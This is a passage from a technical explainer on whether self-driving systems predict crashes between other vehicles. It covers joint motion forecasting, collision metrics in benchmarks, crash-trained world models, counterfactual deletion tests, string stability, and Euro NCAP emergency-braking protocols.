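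The gap between separate and joint forecasts narrows as the crash gets closer. If the system is 95% sure that the second lead vehicle will keep braking and 95% sure that the lead vehicle will carry on, the chance of a crash must be between 90% and 95%, however the two drivers' actions are related. Once a crash is physically unavoidable, accurate separate forecasts would therefore do nearly as well as a joint one. The joint forecast is most useful earlier, while the outcome still depends on whether one driver reacts to the other.

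*Driving is a Game* (2025) makes the related point that separate forecasts are of limited use to a planner because each one averages over everything the other drivers might do. Still, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that separate forecasting remains more popular in competitions because it needs less computing and is easier to score, although interest in joint forecasting is growing.

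The simplest way to get joint forecasts is to combine separate ones. Two vehicles with six possible paths each have 36 combinations. Ettinger and colleagues multiplied the paths' weights for each combination and kept the most likely. Ten vehicles would have about 60 million combinations, so in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues added one vehicle at a time and dropped unlikely combinations along the way. This took 32 milliseconds on average, against 16 for a similar network they had trained to produce joint forecasts directly. Both are fast enough for a moving car, but multiplying the weights still assumes that the drivers ignore each other.

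Training on joint outcomes can also make the forecasts more accurate. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a basic network this way for pairs of interacting road users, the average error for vehicles fell from 4.16 to 3.81 metres over eight seconds but did not change over three seconds.

Joint forecasts can still leave out an unlikely crash. *MotionLM* (2023) explains that models in Waymo's competition for interacting pairs must submit six weighted joint futures. A crash with a 5% chance may be left out in favor of six more likely futures, even though it matters for careful planning. Some of the models that Konstantinidis and colleagues tested avoid this limit because they can generate any number of possible futures. If such a model has learned the right probabilities, a crash with a 5% chance should appear in about five of every 100 futures it generates.

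### Why a predicted crash counts as an error

Templeton expected cars to find such collisions by extrapolating every vehicle's movement. Ettinger and colleagues tried a simple version of this, projecting each vehicle forward at constant velocity for eight seconds and checking whether it would overlap with any other road user's recorded position. They found overlaps for 38% of the vehicles in the standard test scenes and 44% in scenes chosen for their interactions. Neural networks that ignored the other road users still produced overlaps for 28% and 36%. Almost none of these crashes can have happened, because the drivers had turned, slowed or waited. The figures would be lower in ordinary traffic, since Waymo deliberately chose vehicles that do not simply drive straight on, and a shorter forecast would also produce fewer overlaps, but a car that braked for every such crash would still be undrivable.

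Researchers therefore have good reason to treat predicted collisions as a fault, and several benchmarks measure them. The *overlap rate* in Waymo's dataset uses the model's highest-confidence joint forecast. It represents each road user as a rectangle and counts an overlap if a forecast rectangle touches another forecast rectangle, or the recorded position of any other road user in view, at any time in the eight seconds. Each forecast counts at most once, however many vehicles overlap.

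According to *MotionLM*, Waymo ranks competitors by its main measure, *mean average precision*, not by this rate. A model scores higher when it gives high confidence to paths close to the recorded ones. A confident forecast of a crash that never happened lowers the score, as any other wrong path would, but a low-confidence one lowers it only slightly. *MotionLM* adds its own measure of overlap to check that the joint forecasts are consistent.

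Argoverse 2, another common benchmark, contains 250,000 scenes. Models receive five seconds of history and predict the next six. *BEVTraj* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark's collision rate that counts a vehicle if its predicted path comes within 1 metre of another's at the same moment. Forecast paths usually follow the centres of vehicles. If these do, the test would miss most rear-end crashes, because two hatchbacks touch when their centres are about 4.5 metres apart.

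Konstantinidis and colleagues used the Argoverse 2 scores to compare ways of making joint forecasts.

| Method | Average error at the end of the forecast | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, combined afterwards | 2.46 m | 0.94% |
| Similar network, trained on joint outcomes | 2.52 m | 0.93% |
| Best network with a fixed set of six futures | 2.20 m | 0.85% |
| Networks that generate any number of futures | 2.01–2.11 m | 1.1–1.7% |

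By itself, training on joint outcomes barely reduced the predicted collisions. The networks in the last row predicted positions closest to the real ones but also predicted more collisions, which the paper attributes to unrealistic combinations of paths. That explanation is probably right for these recordings, because *A Trajectory-free Crash Detection Framework with Generative Approach and Segment Map Diffusion* (2025) describes Argoverse 2 as a dataset without crash scenarios, so a predicted collision cannot match a real one.

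The scores also cover only the one predicted future in six that comes closest to what happened. Training often does the same, correcting the best of the six and ignoring the rest. In one scene that Konstantinidis and colleagues examined, a network trained this way produced one future in which two vehicles suddenly drove backwards and another in which they stopped abruptly. If such a network forecasts a crash in one of its less likely futures, the crash may be no more meaningful than the reversing.

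Even a study of traffic near real crashes treated every predicted collision as false. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) forecast the movements of drivers passing an earlier accident. None of the lane changes in its test data led to a crash, so it counted any predicted path that crossed another vehicle's recorded path as a "false crash". A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), goes further and excludes collisions by definition, describing true joint prediction as producing "consistent and collision-free future trajectories".

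Waymo's competition for simulated traffic rewards a realistic number of collisions rather than the fewest possible. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that a simulator in which nobody moves would have no collisions. Entrants generate 32 futures for each scene, with up to 128 road users. The score depends on how well these futures match the recordings in speed, distances, collisions and other respects, with collisions and leaving the road each counting double.

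Several entrants tried to minimise collisions anyway. One discarded futures in which road users collided, and another searched for sets of paths that kept clear of each other. Montali and colleagues objected that this was "trimming the tail of the distribution", because distracted drivers do crash. They saw it as a sign that the dataset contains few crashes or that their scoring had limits, and suggested adding more recordings of collisions. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which used the same scoring, found that the collision score usually rises when a model produces fewer collisions, but a model that produces none may lose points.

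The benchmarks push models towards forecasts in which all road users avoid each other, mostly because that is what happens in the recordings. Waymo's scoring would reward a correct forecast of a crash if the test data contained one. Mutual avoidance is the right forecast for nearly all traffic, except in the rare scene where one driver is not looking.

### Training on crashes

Crashes are rare, and *Breaking survivorship bias* describes a further problem with recordings of driving. The drivers and safety operators who collect them resolve most conflicts before anyone gets hurt, so the dangerous situations in the recordings nearly always end well. A model trained on them learns to expect danger to end safely.

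The study tested this on *world models*, which generate video of what a car's camera would record next if the car followed a given path. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a crash involving the filming car. They gave each model one frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, then checked the generated videos for a collision. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced the crash in 9% and 12% of scenes.

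By then it is usually too late to prevent the collision. The models prevented it in ways no driver could. Most often the ego vehicle left the path the researchers had specified, for instance by stopping, or the other vehicle matched its speed, so the gap never closed. In one case a van crossing the road vanished.

The researchers then trained their own model on a roughly equal mix of ordinary driving and videos from an accident collection, most of which showed crashes. Half a second before impact, it produced the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also wrongly produced a collision in 8% of the crash-free videos from that collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models. On ordinary driving, none of the three models exceeded 1%. The test videos came from the same collection as the new model's crash training, which may have given it an advantage. But the low rate of false crashes suggests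 that it was responding to the traffic rather than just associating dashcam footage with accidents.

A crash between two other vehicles would be a harder test because a model would have to predict both paths. Here, the models already had the ego vehicle's future path, which was leading to the collision, and had to predict only the other road user's path.

A collision forecast also has to predict realistically how the vehicles move after impact. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) describes a world model that generated a van passing straight through another vehicle, with no sideways push. After further training on crash videos, the same model generated a realistic push to the right. Such an error would matter a lot in a system predicting whether the wreck will enter its lane, though little in one predicting only whether two vehicles will collide.

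Because real crash data is scarce, several groups generate artificial crashes. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) alters recordings of ordinary driving so that they end in a chosen type of collision after a chosen time. It argues that real crash data is both sparse and unbalanced, with too few examples of some types. *AccidentSim* (2025) builds crash videos from accident reports. It notes that most earlier work on generating dangerous traffic covers the moments before the impact but not what happens to the vehicles afterwards.

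Much of this work concerns crashes that involve the ego vehicle. Dashcams also record other people's crashes, but *BADAS* (2025), which presents a collision predictor from the dashcam company Nexar, treats these recordings as a flaw in existing test collections because they lead models to learn patterns "irrelevant to ego-vehicle safety". Excluding them is sensible for a system that warns drivers about their own next collision. However, it also removes the examples a system could use to learn to forecast a crash between two other vehicles, including one whose wreckage ends up in front of the ego vehicle.

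### Driving without an explicit forecast

Some newer systems have no separate stage where an engineer could look for such a forecast. An *end-to-end* system is a neural network that converts camera images and other sensor data directly into a path for the car, or into steering and braking. If its training data includes human drivers who slow down as two cars ahead get dangerously close, it may learn to slow down in similar scenes. It could do so by associating those images with braking, without representing the collision. As on the A2, an observer could not tell whether the car had slowed down because it forecast a collision.

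Researchers can train a *probe*, a small model that reads a particular fact from the network's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probing to link errors in a driving model's internal predictions to its planning. A probe for whether two other vehicles are about to collide would test for the forecast more directly than watching the car brake. However, finding this information in the network would not prove that the car acts on it.

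World models make the forecast visible again by generating it as video. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, calls the joint forecasting of several road users a simple form of world modelling. A joint forecast gives only positions, but a world model can generate the whole scene, including brake lights, debris and smoke.

A car could use a world model to choose its actions by generating a video for each possible path and scoring the results. *Breaking survivorship bias* tested this on recordings from a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy on a cart. Once the dummy had started to cross, the model trained on accidents favoured braking in every frame tested. Vista did so in only 30% of them, often because its video kept the dummy at a constant distance as the van drove on. Before the crossing began, Vista always correctly favoured continuing, while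 the accident-trained model favoured braking too early in 3 of 30 frames. A forecast that leaves out crashes can therefore lead to the wrong action, though the test covered only a possible collision with the ego vehicle, not one between other road users.

Developers more often describe world models as simulators for training and testing the driving system on rare events before it meets them on the road. In that role, the world model does not run in the car. Even if the simulator can generate a pile-up, the driving system may learn to respond well to one without learning to forecast it.

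### What developers have published

Waymo has published the most detail. Its company statement *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component called the World Decoder, which predicts other road users' behaviour, generates possible paths for the car and helps to check them. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the head of the company's machine-learning platform, also shows driving actions and predictions for other road users as separate outputs of one large model. Waymo's cars therefore explicitly predict what other road users will do, but neither source specifies whether those predictions can include a collision between two other vehicles, or whether the car would brake in response.

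The same 2025 statement gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. A part of the system that combines images with general knowledge can prompt the car to change its route, even if the lane is physically clear. Here the car is responding to an unusual hazard that already exists.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the behaviour of other road users or turn a dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples of dangerous events include a reckless driver leaving the road, a lead vehicle driving into tree branches and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. None of them is a crash between two other vehicles, although engineers might be able to create one with the controls Waymo describes.

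Waymo (2026) presented another model in June, the "reference driver", which simulates how a careful and competent human handles a developing conflict. It updates its predictions of what others will do and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo built it as a standard for comparing driving, so it is not evidence of what the software in the taxis can forecast.

In May 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, posted a video of one of the company's taxis avoiding a crashed car on a Los Angeles freeway. According to 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026), an out-of-control car hit the freeway wall and came to rest in the taxi's path, and the taxi steered around it. The car hit a wall rather than another vehicle, and the report describes an evasive manoeuvre but no forecast of the impact. Detecting the crash as it happened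 would have been enough for the taxi to respond, as it would have been for the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco.

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, describes a world model called OmniDreams that generates realistic camera images that respond to the car's actions. Developers can use it to test driving systems on rare events and on variations that nobody recorded. Like Waymo's announcement, this is a company's account of a simulator, and it doesn't measure what a car on the road can predict.

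Neither Waymo's research nor the Wisconsin study gives a success rate for forecasting real crashes between two other vehicles. Waymo's research reports how far forecast paths are from the recorded ones and how often they overlap. The Wisconsin study reports how often a world model generates a crash involving the ego vehicle.

Templeton said in January 2017 that he knew of no team announcing such a capability, and it is unclear whether this is still true. Waymo and Nvidia do not announce it in these statements, which do not show whether other developers, such as Tesla, Mobileye or the British company Wayve, have done so.

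Every motion forecasting system predicts the behaviour of other road users, so a general claim to do this would not settle whether a system forecasts collisions between other vehicles. A developer would have to report how often its system forecast real crashes of this kind, how long before impact it did so, and how often it forecast crashes that did not happen.

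## How can an outsider tell which vehicles a system responds to?

An outsider has to work this out by changing the traffic around the car, or the recorded traffic its software receives, and observing how the system's behaviour changes. An experiment can time the start of braking, remove a vehicle from the scene, or look for a statistical link between the car's braking and the speed of the second vehicle ahead. Each test can show that a car does more than follow the vehicle directly ahead, but a car could pass all three without ever predicting a crash between other vehicles.

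### Does braking start before the lead vehicle slows?

The timing test relies on when a car begins to slow. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Nonlocal Flow Modeling of Connected Automated Vehicles* (Zhao and Yu, 2025) illustrates the difference with a line of cars approaching a bottleneck. A car under ordinary cruise control begins to slow when the car directly ahead does, whereas one that also uses the speeds of cars further ahead begins when the first of them slows.

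The difference is easier to measure when there are more cars in between. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) explains that each car has to detect a change and respond before the next car can react, so the delays add up along the line. In the traffic model in *Dynamic programming systems for modeling and control of the traffic* (2019), a driver who looks ahead reacts one time step after a distant car brakes, however many cars are in between. If every car takes half a second to respond and three cars separate the ego vehicle from the one that brakes, an ego vehicle that responds only to the car ahead starts to slow after two seconds, compared with half a second for one that detects the braking car directly.

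Electrek applied this test informally to the A2 video when it noticed that the alert sounded before the Corsa braked. A proper test has to exclude other causes. Zhao and Yu point out that cruise control also slows the car if the gap shrinks or its own speed rises, so all the vehicles should first be driving at a steady speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) took this precaution in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, an experiment with a line of eight cars. Their GPS receivers measured speed to within about 0.002 m/s. That is precise enough to detect even gentle slowing almost at once, because a lead vehicle that slows at 0.5 m/s², as if the driver had lifted off the accelerator, loses 0.05 m/s in a tenth of a second. The tester also needs to know when the lead vehicle's brake lights come on, in case the system's camera responds to them.

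An outsider also has to account for the system's own delay, which Gunter and colleagues estimated at 0.15 to 0.99 seconds for the cruise control in seven production cars. If a car with a half-second delay brakes 0.2 seconds after the lead vehicle slows, it must have been responding to something earlier, even though the order of events suggests that it responded only to the lead vehicle. Tests in which the lead vehicle changes are especially hard to interpret. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled a vehicle cutting in, in *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios*, and the cruise control kept responding to the previous lead vehicle until the sensing delay had passed.

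In the three-car example, braking before the crash at 2.74 seconds would show that a system wasn't responding only to the car ahead, but not that it had forecast the crash. The decision to brake came at 1.1 seconds under one of the several-vehicle rules and at 1.0 seconds under a rule based on a forecast. An outsider who doesn't know a system's thresholds could not tell these rules apart from their timing.

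### Removing a vehicle from a recording

Anyone who can run the driving software on recorded traffic can delete a vehicle from the recording, run the software again and compare the results. If deleting the second lead vehicle changes the output, the system was using that vehicle in some way.

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CausalAgents, an early large test of this kind built from Waymo's motion forecasting dataset. Five people examined each 20-second scene, using camera images and a three-dimensional view, and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian that had influenced the driver of the recording car. They were told to include any they were unsure about. A road user counted as "causal" if at least one person marked it, and 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one. Even with this generous rule, only 13% of road users in an average scene were causal.

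Roelofs and colleagues then deleted different groups from the recordings and had several forecasting models predict the recording car's path again. They measured each model's error as the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the model's six forecasts.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error, in either direction |
|---|---|
| All the causal ones | 0.145 m |
| All the others | 0.131 m |
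| An equal number of the others as there were causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Causal road users therefore affected the forecasts nearly three times as much as the same number of others. However, deleting all the supposedly non-causal road users changed the forecasts almost as much as deleting all the causal ones. The change was 25–38% of the original error, depending on the model. In most scenes the forecasts changed by less than 0.1 metres, but in a few they changed by more than a metre, and by as much as eight.

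In one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, about 5%, because the forecasts improved in many scenes and got worse in others. Even deleting the causal road users improved the forecast in 43% of scenes. The 25–38% figures therefore do not measure how much worse the forecasts got.

The labels also lack information needed to test for a response to several vehicles. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect the labellers to follow chains of cause and effect. If the recording car was behind a queue of five cars and the first one braked, the labellers had to mark only the car directly ahead. The second lead vehicle in the three-car example would probably count as irrelevant, and a model that appropriately used it would look unreliable.

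A changed forecast also doesn't show that the model was responding to the deleted vehicle's motion. After some deletions, the predicted paths no longer followed the road layout. Roelofs and colleagues thought this suggested that the models had been inferring the layout from other vehicles. They also suspected that nearly empty scenes were too rare in the training data. When they randomly left out some stationary road users during training, the change in one model's forecasts after deletions fell from 25% to 22% of its error, and its forecasts became more accurate.

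Newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant traffic. In *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), Jost, Paparusso and colleagues repeated the deletions with two newer models, using the same labels. Removing the non-causal road users changed the error by 13% and 17%, and removing the causal ones changed it by 62% and 73%. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes another approach, which adds a network that estimates which road users affect each other and suppresses the rest.

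Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, found a larger effect, but their test was harder. They trained four models on less crowded scenes and tested them on the most crowded ones with the non-causal road users removed, and the error rose by 23–35%. A simple model that received no information about other road users or the map also did 6% worse, so some of the increase came from the scenes.

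Jost and colleagues also trained the same model five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The vehicles that helped the forecasts differed between the five copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random for each copy. If production software behaves like this, the result of a removal test on one version may not hold after the next update.

Planning systems can have the same fault. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) removed road users one at a time from a planner's input. It flagged 150 that should not have mattered. Removing one of these moved the planned path by an average of 0.056 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.041 for the 64 road users that should have mattered. Removing any of the more than 3,000 other irrelevant road users had almost no effect, so the planner's mistakes were concentrated in a few cases.

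### Finding the vehicle that made a driver stop

Removing road users from a scene can also help identify the cause of a stop. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a network on dashcam video from Honda to predict whether a human driver would go or stop. When it predicted a stop, they masked one road user at a time, filled in the background and ran the network again. They presumed the cause was the road user whose removal produced the highest score for "go".

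They compared the answers with human labels, using an accuracy score that also depends on how well the network located the road user.

| Situation | Removal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping in congestion | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| Stopping for a crossing vehicle | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| Steering around a parked vehicle | 39.8% | 6.4% |
| Stopping for a crossing pedestrian | 27.0% | 7.1% |

This procedure identifies what influenced the network's prediction, which may differ from what influenced the driver. The follow-up study *DROID* (2021) uses the same procedure. Congestion was the easiest case, probably because the cause is usually the large vehicle just ahead.

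Li and colleagues describe two situations in which the method can give misleading results. If a driver is waiting behind a car at a red light, removing the car changes nothing, because the light is still red. If several pedestrians are crossing, removing one changes little, because the driver still has to stop for the others. In one such scene, the network gave every pedestrian a high score, apparently because masking one also made the neighbouring pedestrians less clear to the network.

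The second problem matters when the ego vehicle brakes behind two other cars. If both have slowed, removing either one may have no effect, and a tester might conclude that neither mattered. Jost and colleagues avoid this in their forecasting study by using *Shapley values*, which average the effect of adding a road user to every possible combination of the others. If either car alone would make the ego vehicle brake, whichever is added first causes the braking and the second has no further effect. Averaged over both orders, each car gets half the credit.

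Deleting a vehicle from a camera image is harder than deleting it from a list of positions, since the edit may leave traces. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removed pedestrians from real images to test six driving systems, and checked the edits with a separate object detector. The detector found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. In a comparison set where only the lighting had changed, it found the pedestrian in 89.9% of the images. Such a comparison helps show whether a system is reacting to the missing pedestrian or just to an edited picture.

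Some new driving models also output a reason for their actions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object named in a model's explanation, then checks whether the explanation and the planned path both change. An explanation that named the second vehicle ahead as the reason for braking would need the same check, because the explanation alone doesn't show what caused the braking.

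Altering a vehicle is often more informative than deleting it. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) edits single elements of a generated driving video, for example by making a vehicle cut in or brake suddenly. A tester could use such edits to make the second lead vehicle hold its speed instead of braking.

None of these edits isolates the effect of predicting the crash. If the second lead vehicle is removed or doesn't brake, the ego vehicle has no obstacle to brake for and no crash to predict, so a system that predicts collisions and one that only reacts would both keep going. Deleting the lead vehicle seems more promising because it removes the crash but keeps the obstacle, though it also leaves a larger gap in front of the ego vehicle and exposes a vehicle that had been partly hidden. Either change could affect the braking.

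### Does the second lead vehicle's speed explain the braking?

With enough recorded driving, an outsider can fit an equation to a car's behaviour without touching its software. A simple version is:

acceleration = gap term + *b*₁ × (lead vehicle's speed − own speed) + *b*₂ × (second lead vehicle's speed − own speed)

The gap term depends on the distance to the lead vehicle. If *b*₂ is clearly above zero when the equation already includes the lead vehicle's motion, the second lead vehicle seems to have its own influence on the system.

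It is hard to tell which vehicle a system responds to because cars in a line tend to speed up and slow down together. The lead driver is usually following the second lead vehicle, so the second vehicle's speed now helps predict the lead vehicle's speed a moment later. If an equation uses the wrong delay for the lead vehicle, the second vehicle could appear to have an effect it doesn't have. The same could happen if the follower reacts to the lead vehicle's brake lights, or if all the drivers can see the same queue.

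Zhao and Yu add that traffic recordings of human drivers do not show what each driver could see. A lorry, fog or a long distance may have hidden the second vehicle ahead. They therefore used a driving simulator, where each participant drove in a line with three cars ahead and one behind. In one part the participant could see only the nearest car ahead, and in another all three. The front car braked hard for three seconds, at up to 7.5 m/s² in the runs at 70 km/h, and the two cars in between reacted in turn.

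Zhao and Yu fitted an equation for drivers who could see further ahead. It gives the speed of the nearest car a weight of 0.965 per second, the second car 0.050 and the third 0.008. This supports the idea that people look past the car ahead, but the effect is small. In the three-car example, the second lead vehicle is 8 m/s slower than the ego vehicle after one second of braking. With a weight of 0.050, the ego vehicle would decelerate by 0.4 m/s² in response, about as much as easing off the accelerator. If the lead vehicle were 8 m/s slower instead, the ego vehicle would decelerate by 7.7 m/s².

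The published weights have no margins of error, so the smallest could be noise. If the scenarios ran in the order the paper lists them, the participants had already experienced the same braking with a restricted view and may have learned to expect it.

A traffic model that includes conditions further along the road can fit better even when each driver responds only to the car ahead, so a better fit does not by itself mean that drivers are watching several vehicles. Zhao and Yu simulated traffic in which every driver responded only to the car directly ahead, then fitted two traffic-flow models to it. The model in which speed depends on traffic density further along the road fitted better than the one that used only the density at the driver's own position. Most of the extra weight was on the next five metres, which is where a driver following one car would be looking anyway.

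Even a perfect estimate of *b*₂ would not reveal a forecast. The equation already contains the speeds of both vehicles ahead, and therefore their closing speed. Zhao and Yu's first two terms can therefore be written in two ways:

0.965 × (lead − own) + 0.050 × (second − own)

1.015 × (lead − own) − 0.050 × (lead − second)

The first version seems to describe a driver who watches each vehicle separately, and the second a driver who slows down as the lead vehicle closes on the one in front of it. Both versions give the same acceleration in every situation, so no amount of data could distinguish them. A statistical test for forecasting would need a term that changes sharply when the lead vehicle runs out of room, and recordings with enough near-crashes to estimate that term.

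### Speed changes in a line of cars

A line of cars is *string stable* if a small change in speed shrinks as it passes from one car to the next, and string unstable if it grows. A late reaction can easily make it grow. If the lead car slows and the follower reacts late, the gap becomes too short, so the follower has to drop below the lead car's speed to restore it, and the next car then has to respond to a larger change.

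Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 model-year cars from two manufacturers. In the first tests, each car used its cruise control to follow a single vehicle that made planned speed changes. The researchers used recordings of these tests to estimate the constants in the textbook cruise control law, with a delay added. In the fitted models, all seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

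They confirmed this on the road for one of the models. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph (80 km/h), with cruise control at the shortest following setting, and the lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead of it, and the drop grew by roughly 23% per car. The last car slowed by 25 mph, about four times the lead car's drop, and reached the speed at which its cruise control switched off.

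This is what a lead-only response with weak settings would produce, but it doesn't prove that the cars had one. For a long line of identical cars with no delay, the textbook law damps slow changes in speed if:

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* > 2

*T* is the time gap, *k*₁ is the response to an error in the gap, and *k*₂ is the response to a difference in speed. The fitted values for the seven cars on the road give only 0.59, and the cars' delay makes this worse. If each car also responds to the speed of the second car ahead, with strength *k*₃, the left-hand side increases by 4*k*₃*T*. The table uses *k*₁ = 0.05 and *T* = 1.5 seconds, as in the earlier cruise control example.

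| Response to the lead vehicle's speed (*k*₂) | Response to the second lead vehicle's speed (*k*₃) | Left-hand side | Speed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 1.01 | Grow |
| 0.7 | None | 2.21 | Shrink |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.61 | Grow |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.21 | Shrink |

Changes in speed can grow or shrink along a line of cars whether each car responds only to the one ahead or to several vehicles, so an observer can't tell which from the outcome alone. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018) proves that cars can be string stable, meaning that these changes don't grow along the line, without communicating, provided they keep a time gap rather than a fixed distance.

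The first tests by Gunter and colleagues could not have revealed a response to several vehicles, because there was no second lead vehicle. Their test with a line of eight cars is more informative. Their model, in which each car responds only to the one directly ahead, predicted that the last car would slow by 21 mph, but it slowed by at least 25 mph. If the cars had also responded usefully to the second vehicle ahead, the last car should have slowed by less than the model predicted. This is mild evidence that the car tested has no such response, although errors in the model could have hidden a small effect. The team published its data, so anyone can also apply the timing test by checking whether a car began to slow before the one directly ahead did.

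*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares human drivers with simulated cruise control. It uses recordings of 25 people driving one behind another along a straight highway in Hefei, China. In the run the researchers examined most closely, small changes in speed died out. When they replaced the 24 followers with simulated cars using a cruise control model that Gunter and colleagues had calibrated, six waves of slow traffic formed.

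This comparison used real data for the human drivers but a simulation for the other cars, and some of the simulated results are odd. In the calmest of four scenarios, the simulated cars' typical acceleration or braking (the root mean square) was 6.2 m/s², compared with 0.33 for the human drivers. The 2014 Tesla's cruise control could manage at most 4.9 m/s². The model may not have been valid at such low speeds, because the human line averaged 28 km/h in that scenario and Gunter and colleagues had tested their cars only above 40 km/h. The human drivers did not always damp the changes either. In the most disturbed scenario, they were nearly stationary 15% of the time, compared with 36% for the simulated cars.

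Zhou and colleagues attribute the human advantage to the time gaps drivers leave, not to looking further ahead. They found that drivers vary these gaps, and that above roughly 24 km/h the largest gaps grow quickly with speed, which gives a line of cars more room to absorb a disturbance. This explanation is plausible, but they did not control how far ahead the drivers could see, so looking further ahead may have contributed.

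String stability is also a poor guide to crashes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a line of cars can damp small disturbances and still crash when another vehicle cuts in.

### An experiment that would reveal a forecast

To show whether a system forecasts a collision or only responds to several vehicles, a test has to keep the second lead vehicle's behavior the same in every run while changing the lead vehicle's chance of avoiding it. The two lead vehicles should ideally be in the next lane, as in the situation Templeton imagined. If all three vehicles share a lane, the ego vehicle should brake for the second lead vehicle in any case, so braking would not show that it had forecast a collision.

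Suppose the ego vehicle, the lead vehicle and the second lead vehicle are all travelling at 30 m/s, with both lead vehicles in the lane to the left of the ego vehicle. The second lead vehicle starts 67.5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and brakes at 8 m/s². The lead vehicle starts 15 or 45 metres behind the second lead vehicle and keeps its speed.

With the 15-metre gap, the lead driver can avoid a crash only by starting to brake within half a second or starting to swerve within about one second. With the 45-metre gap, braking alone can prevent the crash if it starts within 1.5 seconds. Between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds, therefore, a crash is certain only in the 15-metre run, although the second lead vehicle moves identically in both. Two further runs, in which the second lead vehicle doesn't brake, show whether the lead vehicle's position matters by itself.

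| Second lead vehicle | Gap between the other two | Crash between them, at 1.1–1.5 s | System that brakes for hard braking in the next lane | System that waits for an unavoidable crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 15 m | Unavoidable | Brakes | Brakes |
| Brakes | 45 m | Avoidable | Brakes | Does not brake |
| Holds its speed | 15 m | None coming | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Holds its speed | 45 m | None coming | Does not brake | Does not brake |

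A lead-only system would not brake before the impact in any of these runs, because neither vehicle is in its lane. A system that estimates probabilities might brake gently with the 45-metre gap and harder with the 15-metre one, so the tester should record whether the car brakes and how hard.

The timing has to allow for the system's delay. If the brakes respond half a second after the decision, a decision made between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds produces braking between 1.6 and 2.0 seconds. With the 15-metre gap, the impact comes at 1.94 seconds and the car could not respond to it until about 2.4, so braking before then cannot be a reaction to the crash.

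The lead vehicle also hides roughly half of the second one from the ego vehicle when they are 15 metres apart, and almost none of it at 45 metres. The tester would have to confirm, for instance from the car's display, that the system detects the second lead vehicle in every run. On a track, the two vehicles ahead would have to be soft dummies on remote-controlled platforms, because one of the four runs always ends in a crash. A developer could run the same test more cheaply by feeding the positions and speeds directly into its software.

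Braking only in the first run would show that the system compares the two other vehicles with each other, which none of the experiments above can establish. It would not show how sophisticated the comparison is, because the system might forecast both vehicles' paths or might just follow a rule to brake whenever one vehicle brakes hard and another is closing in behind it.

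## What do track tests and vehicle regulations check?

Official tests are much simpler than that experiment. Most put the vehicle being tested on an otherwise empty track with a single target. This is a good way to check whether it brakes for a car ahead, but it can't show whether the system takes account of anything further away. The main exception is the cut-out test, in which the lead vehicle hides a stationary car and steers around it at the last moment.

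### One target at a time

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets three tests of autonomous emergency braking (AEB) with a car ahead. The target is a soft dummy that the test vehicle can hit without much damage.

| Target | Target's speed | Ego vehicle's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 km/h | 10–80 km/h |
| Slower | 20–70 km/h | 30–130 km/h |
| Braking | Same as the ego vehicle's, until the target brakes at 4 m/s² | 30–130 km/h |

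The manufacturer can choose to have the collision warning tested instead of the automatic braking when the target is stationary and the test speed is 60 km/h or higher. In tests with a slower-moving target, the closing speed is never more than 60 km/h. Laboratories offset the target sideways in some runs so that the two cars overlap only partly.

The braking test is the one most like the start of a pile-up. The ego vehicle follows one second behind the target, which then brakes at 4 m/s². At 110 km/h, the gap is about 31 metres and the target takes another 117 metres to stop. An ego vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 58 metres to stop, and it could start braking as late as about 2.7 seconds after the target and still avoid a collision.

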